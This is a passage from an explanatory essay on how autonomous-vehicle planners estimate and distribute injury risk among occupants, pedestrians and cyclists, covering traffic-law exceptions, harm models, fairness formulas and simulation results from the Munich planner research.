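Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets an overall level of safety, by requiring the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with them than without them. A fleet could meet both aims while moving some risk from its occupants to pedestrians, as long as total risk fell. The statement could restrict how cars distribute risk among people, but the Act does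 not require it to. The government asked for evidence on the statement in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, no federal rule governs how driverless cars choose between harms. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment and crash protection, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In 2016, the agency asked companies to explain how their software resolved conflicts between safety, mobility and legality. One example was a conflict between the safety of one car's occupants and that of another's. A year later, the agency dropped ethics from the topics it asked companies to address. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and their rules mostly cover permits, insurance and obedience to traffic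 law.

China relies on national pilot schemes and local regulations, including Shenzhen's from 2022 and Beijing's from 2025. These mostly cover testing, permits and supervision. National guidelines from 2023, for example, call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Such rules affect overall safety but leave companies to decide how to weigh one kind of harm against another. In 2025, the science ministry published non-binding ethical guidelines for research on automated driving that put people's safety first.

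The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 39003, a voluntary standard on the ethics of driverless cars, in 2023. It lists ethical questions that designers of fully autonomous vehicles should consider but gives no guidance on the answers, so a company could follow it with almost any weighting of harm to people and the environment.

### When obeying traffic law increases the danger

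Under nearly all of these systems, the car is supposed to obey traffic law, but doing so is occasionally more dangerous than breaking it. For instance, a car may be able to avoid hitting a child only by crossing a solid line.

In Germany, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must first stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a remote human supervisor and sends the data they need to decide whether to approve it. Examples in the government's notes include driving round a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road and passing a traffic light stuck on red. The supervisor can also suggest a manoeuvre, but the car must refuse any that would endanger someone.

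This cannot work in an emergency, when there is no time to call anyone. According to the notes, the car has to handle sudden problems by itself. Section 1e requires it to obey traffic law and to avoid damage, but doesn't state which comes first when it cannot do both. The priority for human life suggests that the car may cross the line to avoid hitting the child, but that priority is about weighing interests such as life and property, and a traffic rule isn't obviously one of those.

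Since 2018, California has required companies that want to deploy driverless cars to certify that the cars can obey traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. This exception would allow an illegal swerve to protect someone, but not an illegal overtake to save time.

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) asked how far such exceptions should go. They examined two breaches, speeding and mounting the pavement. Their main evidence was a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales with 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces, charities and private individuals. They also asked experts they knew for their views.

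Some respondents opposed speeding in all circumstances. They argued that any tolerance would become the new speed limit, and that a car should never begin a manoeuvre that requires speeding. Others would allow it for a few purposes, such as finishing an overtake before an oncoming vehicle arrives. One suggestion was to limit the breach to five or ten seconds. No respondent wanted cars to travel much faster than the limit.

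Mounting the pavement had more support. Most respondents accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, if the car could keep pedestrians and cyclists safe. A small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. British law already protects a human driver who leaves the road to save a life. The software would have to recognise that it was in such an emergency and that the pavement was clear.

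The respondents chose to take part, so these proportions are a poor guide to public opinion. The proportions are better evidence that informed people disagree even about simple traffic rules.

Reed and colleagues see two further problems with strict obedience to traffic law. Human drivers commit many small breaches that nobody notices or prosecutes, while a driverless car records each breach it commits. A very cautious car can also surprise the people around it. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, which he linked partly to where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions.

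Reed and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down every justified exception in advance. They want governments to define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores outcomes so that the car can compare obeying a rule with breaking it. This is essentially a cost function with publicly chosen weights. Lawmakers would avoid having to list every exception, but they would have to agree on the weights, and other road users might find it harder to predict what the car would do. Reed and colleagues themselves stress that predictability is part of safety.

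### Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line

Two studies from Delft University of Technology examine the problem in everyday driving. For an interview study, Suryana and colleagues showed 18 experts, 12 from academia and 6 from industry, a video of an automated car behind a cyclist. The cyclist was riding at half the car's speed, and a solid double yellow line prohibited overtaking. The opposite lane was empty, and the car's passenger had an important meeting to get to. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why.

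The only expert who said the car should stay behind the cyclist was also the only one with a background in the legal side of automated vehicles. Several others said it should overtake, because following for a long time could stress the cyclist and tempt frustrated drivers into worse manoeuvres. Across the interviews, the experts accepted that a car could break traffic rules in some circumstances, but not that it could compromise safety.

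The study's main questions were about what the car would do, and many participants never said what it ought to do, so the answers don't show that 17 of the 18 experts favoured breaking the law. Several expected a human to take control and overtake, which is impossible in a driverless car. The study is more useful for the experts' reasons than for the number who gave each answer.

The second study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), simulated a similar case, in which a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane road with no oncoming traffic. It compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large gap. The researchers scored each of these four trajectories from 0 to 1 for a policymaker, who cared about staying in lane, the driver, who cared about time, and the cyclist, who cared about safety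 and comfort. They then multiplied each score by a weight and added the results.

With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the result from one trajectory to another. Suryana and colleagues say they are exposing the tension between legality and other concerns, not endorsing the illegal manoeuvre.

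The result also depends heavily on how the model scores legality. A car two metres over the line still gets about 67% of full marks for that moment, and the model averages these scores over the whole trajectory, so breaking the law lowers the total only slightly. A police officer might give the same manoeuvre zero, as the researchers acknowledge. The model also has no minimum passing distance, although German law requires drivers to leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in towns. A tight overtake could break that rule as well as the one against crossing the line.

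For common cases like this one, lawmakers can write an exception into the traffic rule. Britain lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, if the road is clear. A driverless car can follow that rule without having to decide whether to break the law. Where no such exception exists, the safest course for a designer is to let the planner break traffic law only to reduce danger to people, never to save time. That matches California's rule, but in Germany it remains legally uncertain without a supervisor's approval.

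### What is fixed and what is open

| Status | Choice | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Weighting people by age, gender or similar characteristics when danger to life is unavoidable | Germany, EU type approval |
| Forbidden | Ranking the lives of people outside below those of occupants | EU type approval |
| Required | Giving human life the highest priority over other interests | Germany |
| Required | Driving at least as safely as a careful and competent human | Aim of the British safety principles |
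| Required | Being able to obey traffic law, except where a breach makes people safer | California |
| Left open | Whether to endanger one person to save several | No explicit rule in any of these laws |
| Left open | How to compare a small chance of death with a likely serious injury | No explicit rule in any of these laws |
| Left open | How much extra weight to give vulnerable road users | EU rules support considering their vulnerability but set no figure |
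| Left open | Whether a car may break a traffic rule in an emergency without human approval | Section 1e of the German Act |

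## Estimating the risk of injury to each person

A planner must estimate the risk to each person on each trajectory before it can apply weights. The collision probability and harm value used in that estimate both depend on approximations, some of which make one person's danger look larger or smaller than another's.

### How likely a collision is

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes the forecasts used by the planner he built with colleagues in Munich. A neural network takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it predicts the road user's most likely position and how far the true position may lie from it in each direction. Together, these define a two-dimensional normal distribution, shaped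 like a hill with its peak at the most likely position.

The planner then calculates where its own car would be at that moment on a given trajectory and lays the car's outline over the probability distribution of the other vehicle's position. The share of the distribution inside the outline is the probability of a collision. To allow for the other vehicle's length, Geisslinger adds separate distributions for its front and rear.

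The planner repeats this for each moment in the next two seconds, multiplies each probability by the harm value at that moment, and keeps the highest result as the person's risk on that trajectory. Adding the results would count the same uncertainty many times, because a cyclist who is closer than forecast at one moment is probably still closer a tenth of a second later. But the highest result is only a lower limit on the overall risk. It also ignores how long the danger lasts, so two seconds beside a cyclist score the same as half a second at the same distance, although the longer pass gives her more time to wobble.

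Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities reflect only uncertainty about where other people will go. Errors in detecting people and in steering the car would add more uncertainty.

Calculating the probabilities accurately is also slow. The usual reference method, Monte Carlo sampling, draws thousands of random positions from the forecast and counts how many overlap the car. In *MoCCA*, Kern and Birkner (2026) timed it at 13.5 milliseconds per estimate with 10,000 samples. A planner that checks 100 trajectories at 20 moments against five road users needs 10,000 estimates. Calculating them one after another would take more than two minutes, but a planner that runs ten times a second has only a tenth of a second to finish them all.

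Kern and Birkner's own method replaces each vehicle with a single circle, which slides along the vehicle's centreline to the point nearest the other vehicle. It is about 300 times faster, but the circle extends beyond the sides of the car. In one test, two cars passed 1.1 metres apart, and the standard deviation of their relative position was half a metre in each direction. With little uncertainty about the cars' headings, sampling gave a collision probability of 0.023 and the sliding circle gave 0.325. As a rough check, the gap was 2.2 standard deviations, and a normally distributed error exceeds that on one side only about 1.4% of the time, so the sampling figure is much closer to the truth.

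Engineers often accept risk estimates that are too high because high estimates make the car keep a greater distance. This is sensible when the car can stay further away from everyone. But if it has to pass between two people, overestimating one person's risk makes the car pass closer to the other.

### How badly it would hurt someone

The Munich harm model starts from how much a collision changes a person's speed. Suppose a road user of mass m, moving at speed v, collides with another of mass M, moving at speed V. The first road user's change in speed is

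Δv = M / (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction in front of it gives most of the change to whichever is lighter.

If a 1,500-kg car hits a standing 75-kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 29 km/h and the car's by little more than 1 km/h. If the same car hits a 15,000-kg lorry head-on, both at 50 km/h, the car's velocity changes by about 91 km/h and the lorry's by 9 km/h. These figures follow from conservation of momentum if the two move off together after the impact, so they overstate the change in a glancing collision.

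A second formula turns the change in speed into the harm value, H:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b·Δv − c))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from near 0 to near 1 as Δv increases. The number a sets how large Δv must be before the curve climbs, b sets how steeply it climbs, and c shifts it according to which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these numbers to data from the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government sample of police-reported crashes. They fitted one curve for protected people, such as car occupants, and another for unprotected people, such as pedestrians and cyclists. At the same Δv, unprotected people have a higher harm value.

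German crash data show that cyclists can face a much higher risk of severe or fatal injury than people in cars at the same impact speed. In *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a cyclist's risk is above 20% at 20 km/h and almost 80% at 60 km/h. For people in a car at 60 km/h, the risk is about 30% if the impact is to the cabin and below 20% if it is to the front or back.

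Some models account for the point of impact in more detail. In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) cover each vehicle with several circles and give every pair of circles its own severity weight. With three circles per vehicle, one risk estimate takes less than half a millisecond. But they set the weights by hand for a demonstration: 20 for contact between one car's front and the other's middle, 5 for front-to-front contact, and 1 for any other contact.

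Their severity measure is also the crash energy of the whole collision, so it doesn't show which person would be hurt. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it combines the injury curves of two vehicles into a single probability that someone in either vehicle is injured. That probability is useful for an overall safety target, but a planner that divides risk among people needs a separate one for each person.

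### What counts as serious

The Munich harm value is the probability that a person's worst injury is grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). The scale runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for injuries that are usually fatal. Grade 3 is serious, and a broken thigh bone is a typical example. Injuries at or above this threshold are labelled MAIS3+, where MAIS stands for maximum AIS.

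A harm value of 0.4 therefore means a 40% chance of at least one serious injury if the collision happens. Multiplying it by the collision probability gives that person's chance of serious injury from the trajectory. *Will it stop?* (2026) assesses automatic emergency braking in a similar way, multiplying the probability that the system fails at a given speed by the probability of injury in a collision at that speed. The result is a worst case, since even a failed intervention may slow the car.

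The single threshold hides large differences in severity. Someone who dies and someone who recovers fully from a broken thigh both count as seriously injured. Someone with a grade 2 ankle injury doesn't, even if it leaves a permanent limp.

A planner that uses Geisslinger and colleagues' harm value treats death and lifelong disability as equally bad. That is a judgment about how the two compare, though the researchers say they deliberately avoided making one.

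The proportion of serious injuries that are fatal depends heavily on speed. *Profiting from correlations* (2016) reports 192 severe injuries and 4 deaths in German two-car collisions where the change in speed was 21 to 30 km/h, and 21 severe injuries and 7 deaths where it was above 70 km/h. German law gives human life the highest priority, but a planner cannot use an MAIS3+ figure alone to determine which trajectory is more likely to kill.

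The car could use a second curve for deaths. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) uses a simple one for people in the front seats in a frontal crash: (Δv/71)⁴, where Δv is the change in speed in miles per hour. Doubling Δv makes death 16 times as likely, up to a maximum probability of 1. Someone would then have to decide how many serious injuries are as bad as one death.

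### Age and sex

The Munich model leaves out age and sex, in line with the German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics. But age affects how badly people are hurt. *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* (2022) estimates how often vehicle occupants in crashes suffer severe spine injuries. In the raw data, the rate was 3.5% for people aged 16 to 19 and 4.2% for those 65 and over. The sample was not random, and one method of correcting for this changed the rates to 1.8% and 12.8%. Two other methods also gave the oldest group a rate above 11%.

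The evidence on sex is less clear. With one correction, men and women had almost the same rate, but with another, the rate for men was about twice that for women. These figures cover only one part of the body and are very uncertain.

A planner that ignores age gives every pedestrian the average harm value of the pedestrians in its crash records. It will usually underestimate the harm to an 80-year-old and overestimate the harm to a 25-year-old. Including age would make the estimates more accurate. But younger people would then have lower harm values, so the planner would direct danger towards them, which is close to what the bans are meant to prevent.

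### Problems with the crash records

Errors in crash records carry over into the harm curves. In the US data, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than the same hit on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger corrected this by making the curves symmetrical. But a planner usually has no data on how many people are in another car or where they are sitting, so it gives a car carrying five people the same single harm value as a car carrying one.

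Police usually grade injuries on a coarser scale than AIS, so fitting an MAIS3+ curve to their reports presumably requires a conversion. They probably also never hear about many harmless bumps, and leaving those out makes the average collision look more harmful than it is. The German data also contain too many severe crashes. When *Profiting from correlations* adjusts for this, its estimate of the share of crashes with a change in speed above 70 km/h falls by about a quarter.

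The curves are least reliable at the extremes. Geisslinger's curve gives a small amount of harm even when the change in speed is zero. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses its curve for minor injuries in rear-end crashes only up to 85 km/h, because above that speed that curve is inconsistent with the curves for worse injuries.

Nearly all these data come from cars with human drivers. A given change in speed should injure a person in much the same way whether or not a human was driving. Crashes involving driverless cars would be a useful check on this, but too few have been serious so far. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,477 US crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025. Nobody was hurt in 1,336 of them, the worst injury was minor in 109, and it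 was moderate or worse in only 32. More than half of the automated vehicles were stopped or parked before the crash.

The researchers trained a model to predict which of these three groups a crash belonged to, adding artificial crash records because few of the real crashes involved injuries. Their best version was right about 87% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting "no injury". It recognised 18% of the crashes with minor injuries and none of those with anything worse.

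Li and colleagues did find a plausible pattern in the model's predictions, with the chance of a moderate or worse injury rising from about 1% on roads with speed limits up to 35 mph to 2.7% on roads with limits of 50 mph or more. Even a much better model of this kind could not supply harm values, because the data give only the worst injury in each crash, not the injury to each person, and the model uses the speed limit rather than the speed of impact.

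### A pedestrian steps out

The example and numbers here are invented. A driverless car with one occupant is on a town street when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. An empty parked vehicle is on the right, and a cyclist is approaching on the left. The car may not be able to stop in time, and its planner compares three trajectories. Each cell in the table shows the collision probability multiplied by the harm value.

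| Option | Pedestrian | Occupant | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brake in lane | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240 | 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 2. Brake and swerve right into the parked vehicle | 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 | 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.100 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 3. Brake and swerve left towards the cyclist | 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 | 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.010 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.120 | 0.136 |

In option 1, the pedestrian and the occupant have the same collision probability because they would be in the same collision. The pedestrian's harm value is 40 times the occupant's because she is unprotected and hitting her would barely slow the car. In option 2, the occupant bears most of the risk. In option 3, the cyclist bears most of it, and her harm value is high because she and the car are moving towards each other.

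Adding the risks is only one way to compare the options, but it shows that a small error in one estimate can change which option has the lowest total. Option 3's total is just 0.009 lower than option 2's. If the probability of hitting the cyclist is 0.22 instead of 0.20, option 3's total rises to 0.148 and option 2's becomes the lowest. Kern and Birkner's two estimates for the same near miss differ by 0.3, which is much more than this error of 0.02.

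The sliding circle's errors can change the order because they don't raise every probability by the same factor. The method can greatly exaggerate the risk in a near miss, but it can't raise a probability of 0.80 by more than a quarter, since no probability can exceed 1. In this example, it could overstate the cyclist's risk enough to send the car into the parked vehicle.

It is more certain that option 1 ranks last. The probability of hitting the pedestrian would have to be about 0.35, not 0.60, for its total to match option 2's. It is therefore fairly clear that swerving lowers the total, but not which way the car should swerve. If the planner defaulted to braking in its lane because the direction was uncertain, it would choose the option with clearly the highest total. A default for uncertain cases should choose only among the options whose totals are too close to rank reliably.

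The choice of injury threshold could also change how the options rank. Suppose one in five serious injuries to the pedestrian or cyclist would be fatal, compared with one in twenty for the occupant. Option 2 would then have about 0.014 expected deaths and option 3 about 0.026. Option 3 would have the lowest total risk of serious injury but almost twice as many expected deaths as option 2.

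## Choosing a rule for sharing risk among people

If the planner in the example minimised total risk, it would choose option 3 and swerve towards the cyclist. She did nothing to cause the danger, yet she would bear almost 90% of the remaining risk. Hölzer warns that a whole fleet could have this problem, because software can reduce crashes while moving danger from occupants to vulnerable road users. Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020), accepts the usual aim of minimising injuries and deaths, but argues that carmakers should also follow a principle of fairness when their cars distribute risk.

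Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich built a planner that uses formulas for several ideas of fairness. It excludes trajectories that exceed a risk limit, then scores the rest on total risk, equality, the worst possible harm and responsibility for the danger.

### Sorting the trajectories

The planner generates candidates by varying how far along the road and how far to the side the car will be at the end of the plan. It joins each end point to the car's current position with a smooth curve that avoids sudden changes in acceleration. After estimating everyone's risk on each candidate, it sorts the candidates into four levels, from best to worst:

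1. Valid trajectories, which pass every check.
2. Trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk.
3. Trajectories that include a collision in the plan itself.
4. Trajectories that the car cannot physically follow.

The planner chooses only from the best level that contains at least one trajectory.

Societies already limit risk on the road indirectly, through speed limits and rules on following distance. The maximum acceptable risk is such a limit expressed as a number. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest using the safety of human drivers as a first guide to that number, but expect the public to demand much greater safety from driverless cars.

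When the planner checks its own car against the limit, it combines the risks from every possible collision. If the occupant faces a risk of 0.1 from one vehicle and 0.2 from another, the combined risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. The planner doesn't do this for other road users, because its sensors may miss some of the vehicles that endanger them.

Geisslinger's thesis demonstrates the limit on a simulated rural road, with a slow scooter ahead and a stream of lorries coming the other way. Without a limit, the planner overtook because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighed the risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stayed behind the scooter without needing a rule about scooters or passing distances. But the result depended on how far ahead it planned, since a plan covering one second instead of two could miss the danger until the car had already pulled out.

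Geisslinger tried different limits in 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the harm values of all the collisions. Without a limit, the total was 15.21. It fell to 14.13 with a limit of one in a thousand, 13.32 with one in ten thousand and 12.00 with one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with one in a million. He attributes the rise to the simulation, in which other vehicles don't react, so a car that slows down or stops may get hit. The limit hardly changed how the harm was divided between the car and other road users.

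These limits apply to each two-second plan, so tiny risks can add up. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, so a car that was always at a risk of one in 100,000 per period would seriously injure someone about every 56 hours on average. At one in ten million, it would do so about every 5,600 hours. The EU's suggested target is one death per ten million hours. A real car would spend most of its time far below the limit, but the limit still can't replace an overall safety standard.

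### The four parts of the risk cost

The planner calculates a risk cost, J, for each trajectory in the chosen level:

J = w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁S

T measures total risk, E inequality, M the worst possible harm and S the discount for responsibility. Each w is a weight. For valid trajectories, the planner adds penalties for discomfort and delay to J.

Total risk is the sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of people, n:

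T = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

This is the utilitarian part of the formula. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual driving study as evidence that most road users prefer it. They divide by n so that the term stays between 0 and 1 even on a crowded street.

Geisslinger's thesis describes a case in which minimising total risk looks unfair. One option gives a single person a 50% chance of a collision with a harm value of 1. The other gives each of two people a 50% chance of a collision with a harm value of 0.6. The total risks are 0.5 and 0.6, so minimising the total means choosing the first option, which puts all the risk on one person.

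The equality term counters this by comparing the risks of every pair of people:

E = (sum of the differences between all pairs of risks) / (number of pairs)

Equalizing risk would be a terrible rule on its own. In another of Geisslinger's cases, a car following it would choose a guaranteed collision with a harm value of 1 for each of two people over a 10% chance of a collision with a harm value of 0.1 for one of them, because the first option gives both people the same risk.

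The worst-harm term ignores probability:

M = (highest harm value)^γ

Geisslinger and colleagues included this term because T and E have the same value for a likely minor collision as for an unlikely devastating one with the same risk. They trace the idea to Rawls. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the term, which would otherwise be much larger than the others because most collisions are so unlikely.

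Like any maximin rule, this one can let a remote danger outweigh a near-certain one. It can also make the car respond to collisions that are practically impossible. The planner's forecasts use normal distributions, which never fall to zero, so there is some probability of hitting even a cyclist well out of the way. A designer could ignore probabilities below a cut-off, but would have to choose the cut-off.

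The last part of the formula reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger:

S = (r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ) / n

Here r is a person's share of responsibility, from 0 up to but not including 1. With an r of 0.3, 70% of that person's risk counts towards the total. The discount doesn't affect the equality and worst-harm terms, so those terms still give a careless pedestrian some protection.

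The paper's preprints omit the division by n in S, which seems to be a mistake. With three people and an r of 0.5, the formula as printed would subtract more than the pedestrian's whole contribution to T. The total-risk part would then reward the car for endangering her, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent.

### Working out who is responsible

Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility for three reasons, one of which is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates each road user's reachable set, which is everywhere they could legally and physically be at each moment. If a cyclist would have to leave this set for a collision to happen, she is responsible for avoiding the collision.

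The planner also assigns responsibility for the danger a vehicle brings to the road. Cars and lorries get a small share however well they are driven, and heavier vehicles get more. Responsibility also depends on who has room to prevent the collision, so in a rear-end crash the planner assigns it to the vehicle behind.

They argue that this is fair and that it discourages abuse. If pedestrians knew that a driverless car would always stop for them, some might step out whenever they liked. But a discount hidden in a formula would probably not deter anyone, since a pedestrian would have to know about it and expect it to make a difference. Geisslinger accepts that people may see the discount as a punishment.

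The software can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. If a vehicle brakes suddenly because of something the driverless car can't detect, the planner may treat a reasonable response as a violation. Even with perfect information, somebody would have to decide how large r should be for each violation, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave that to future research.

### Applying the rules to the pedestrian

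In the example, the car can brake in its lane (option 1), swerve into the parked vehicle (option 2) or swerve towards the cyclist (option 3). The table compares the options under each rule. The equality figures are summed differences, not divided by the number of pairs, and the totals are not divided by the number of people.

| Rule | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
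| Least total risk | 0.246 | 0.145 | 0.136 | Option 3 |
| Most equal risks | 0.480 | 0.200 | 0.228 | Option 2 |
| Least worst harm | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Option 2 |
| Least total risk, pedestrian's r = 0.3 | 0.174 | 0.132 | 0.134 | Option 2 |
| Least total risk, pedestrian's r = 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.118 | 0.132 | Option 1 |

The equality rule selects option 2 based only on the gap between the highest and lowest risks, because with three people the summed differences always equal twice that gap. In option 2, the cyclist's risk is 0 and the occupant's is 0.100, which gives 0.200. If option 2 also exposed the cyclist to a risk of 0.045, the same as the pedestrian's, the figure would fall to 0.110. Option 2 would then score much better under the rule, although nobody would be safer and the cyclist would be worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

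The worst-harm rule selects option 2 because the cyclist faces no collision there. Suppose her forecast chance of a collision in options 1 and 2 were instead one in a billion, with the same harm value of 0.60 as in option 3. All three options would then tie under the rule.

Responsibility matters if the pedestrian stepped out unlawfully. As r rises, her injuries count for less, and the least-total rule switches from option 3 to option 2 at about 0.23 and from option 2 to option 1 at about 0.52. Between those values, the planner protects the cyclist by putting more risk on the occupant, who did not cause the danger either. Above 0.52, it brakes in its lane and leaves the pedestrian with a risk of 0.240, more than five times her risk in option 2. The actual total is then 0.246, the highest of the three options, because the discount does not make her injuries less likely.

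Gerdes's view that the car should resolve a conflict with whoever caused it, without involving anyone else, also leads to option 1. This may seem fair to an adult who stepped out while looking at her phone but much less fair to a small child, and the car may not be able to tell the two apart.

With equal weights, the combined formula chooses option 2 for any allowed value of γ and however responsible the pedestrian is, because option 2 does well on both equality and worst harm. But equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. If γ is 1, options 2 and 3 differ by 0.30 on worst harm and only 0.003 on average risk, so the worst-harm term has a hundred times as much effect on that comparison as the average-risk term. The choice of γ is therefore partly moral, although it looks technical.

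The planner's sorting could also decide the outcome before the planner calculates any costs. Option 1 probably ends in a collision with the pedestrian, and option 2 probably ends in one with the parked vehicle. If the planner puts both in the level for planned collisions, only option 3 remains, and the car swerves towards the cyclist whatever weights the designer has set. The thesis describes a different fallback, in which the planner compares all the trajectories when none is below the risk limit. That fallback is better for an emergency like this because the fairness terms can affect the choice.

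### Testing the planner against a selfish one

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a set of simulated driving problems. One, the selfish planner, minimised only the risk to its own car, and the other, the standard planner, didn't consider risk. The scenarios covered cities, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some replayed recorded traffic, and researchers designed others to be dangerous. Such scenarios are hard to solve. In a 2023 competition that used them, the winning entries in the two phases solved only 36% and 50%.

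In the 2022 preprint, the researchers gave all the principles equal weight as an example. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group. The car's risks were about the same under the combined planner as under the selfish one, but risks to other road users, especially vulnerable ones, were much lower under the combined planner. The planners differed less in the harm from actual collisions, which was similar for other road users as a whole.

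Geisslinger's thesis repeated the test with the average weights from an online survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. It also tested each of these rules alone. The table gives the sum of the harm values from all collisions.

| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
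| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half and raised harm to its own car by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift from vulnerable road users to the car. The table also shows a shift about twice as large to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23. These figures are the harm to all other road users minus the harm to vulnerable road users, which leaves mainly people in other vehicles.

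Compared with the standard planner, the combined one reduced harm to every group, as the German Ethics Commission wanted, but not "in equal measure". Harm fell by 23% for the planner's own car and by 81% for vulnerable road users.

The results for the separate rules give weaker support for the fairness terms. Minimising total risk alone produced the least harm overall, and harm to vulnerable road users was almost as low as with the combined planner, so most of the improvement over the selfish planner seems to come simply from counting everyone's risk. The equality rule alone protected vulnerable road users best but caused much more harm to the car. The worst-harm rule alone did little better than a planner that ignored risk, presumably because it kept avoiding severe but very unlikely collisions.

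These comparisons rest on few injuries. Each harm value is a probability of serious injury, so a total of 15.21 corresponds to about 15 seriously injured people in 2,000 scenarios. Overall, the combined and selfish planners differ by only a third of one serious injury. The difference for vulnerable road users is larger, at about two injuries, but could still change with another set of scenarios. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the simulations produced little accident data.

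The other vehicles also followed fixed paths, whatever the driverless car did, so one could drive slowly into the back of it, which a human driver would normally avoid. Because only the driverless car could prevent a collision, the researchers couldn't test the responsibility term and left it out. As a result, there are no results for the term that could most easily change who gets hurt in the pedestrian example.

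In any given scenario, the planners' trajectories usually looked almost the same. But when Geisslinger compared the total-risk, equality and worst-harm rules, each pair had some scenarios in which the chosen positions after two seconds were more than 15 metres apart. Those scenarios would be useful for testing whether people agree with what the rules do.

All these results use the risks that the driverless car calculates. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that a car can lower the risk it calculates while raising the risk from another road user's perspective. Its planner can calculate risk from each perspective, and the results generally differed. For instance, when the car's own plan was hard for others to predict, the planner treated it as risky and drove more conservatively. A car could therefore distribute risk equally by its own estimates and still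 frighten or endanger a cyclist who didn't know what it was about to do.

### Ranking harms instead of adding them

Adding risks together allows a large benefit to one person to outweigh a small loss to another, which a strict priority rules out. *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses lexicographic optimisation, a form of strict priority in which a lower-ranked harm counts only when the options tie on every higher-ranked harm.

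A ranking is easy to explain, and nobody has to decide how many broken legs equal a death. But a tiny difference in a higher-ranked item can override a huge difference in a lower-ranked one. Geisslinger's thesis describes a proposal with eight rules, including "Do not harm people outside the vehicle" and "Do not harm passengers", which designers can order according to different moral views. In the pedestrian example, the combined risks to people outside the vehicle are 0.240, 0.045 and 0.126 for options 1, 2 and 3, so a car that puts those people first chooses option 2.

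If the passenger has strict priority, the car chooses option 1. Option 3 would add just 0.004 to the passenger's risk and reduce the risk to people outside by 0.114, but under this rule that reduction can't justify any added risk to the passenger. The designer could treat passenger risks within, say, 0.01 of each other as a tie, and the car would then choose option 3. But someone has to choose that margin, and much like a weight, it affects how much extra passenger risk the car accepts to protect people outside.

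Rankings can also grow long. Researchers cited in the thesis built an example rulebook with 15 rules and estimated that a driverless car in a city like Singapore would need about 200. Franziska Poszler, who worked on the Munich planner, told European Scientist that earlier approaches stalled because a car would often have had to break some principle whatever it did. She thinks weighing probabilities allows finer distinctions. Her objection is stronger against absolute rules than against rankings, because a ranking specifies which rule to break.

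### Putting duties before costs

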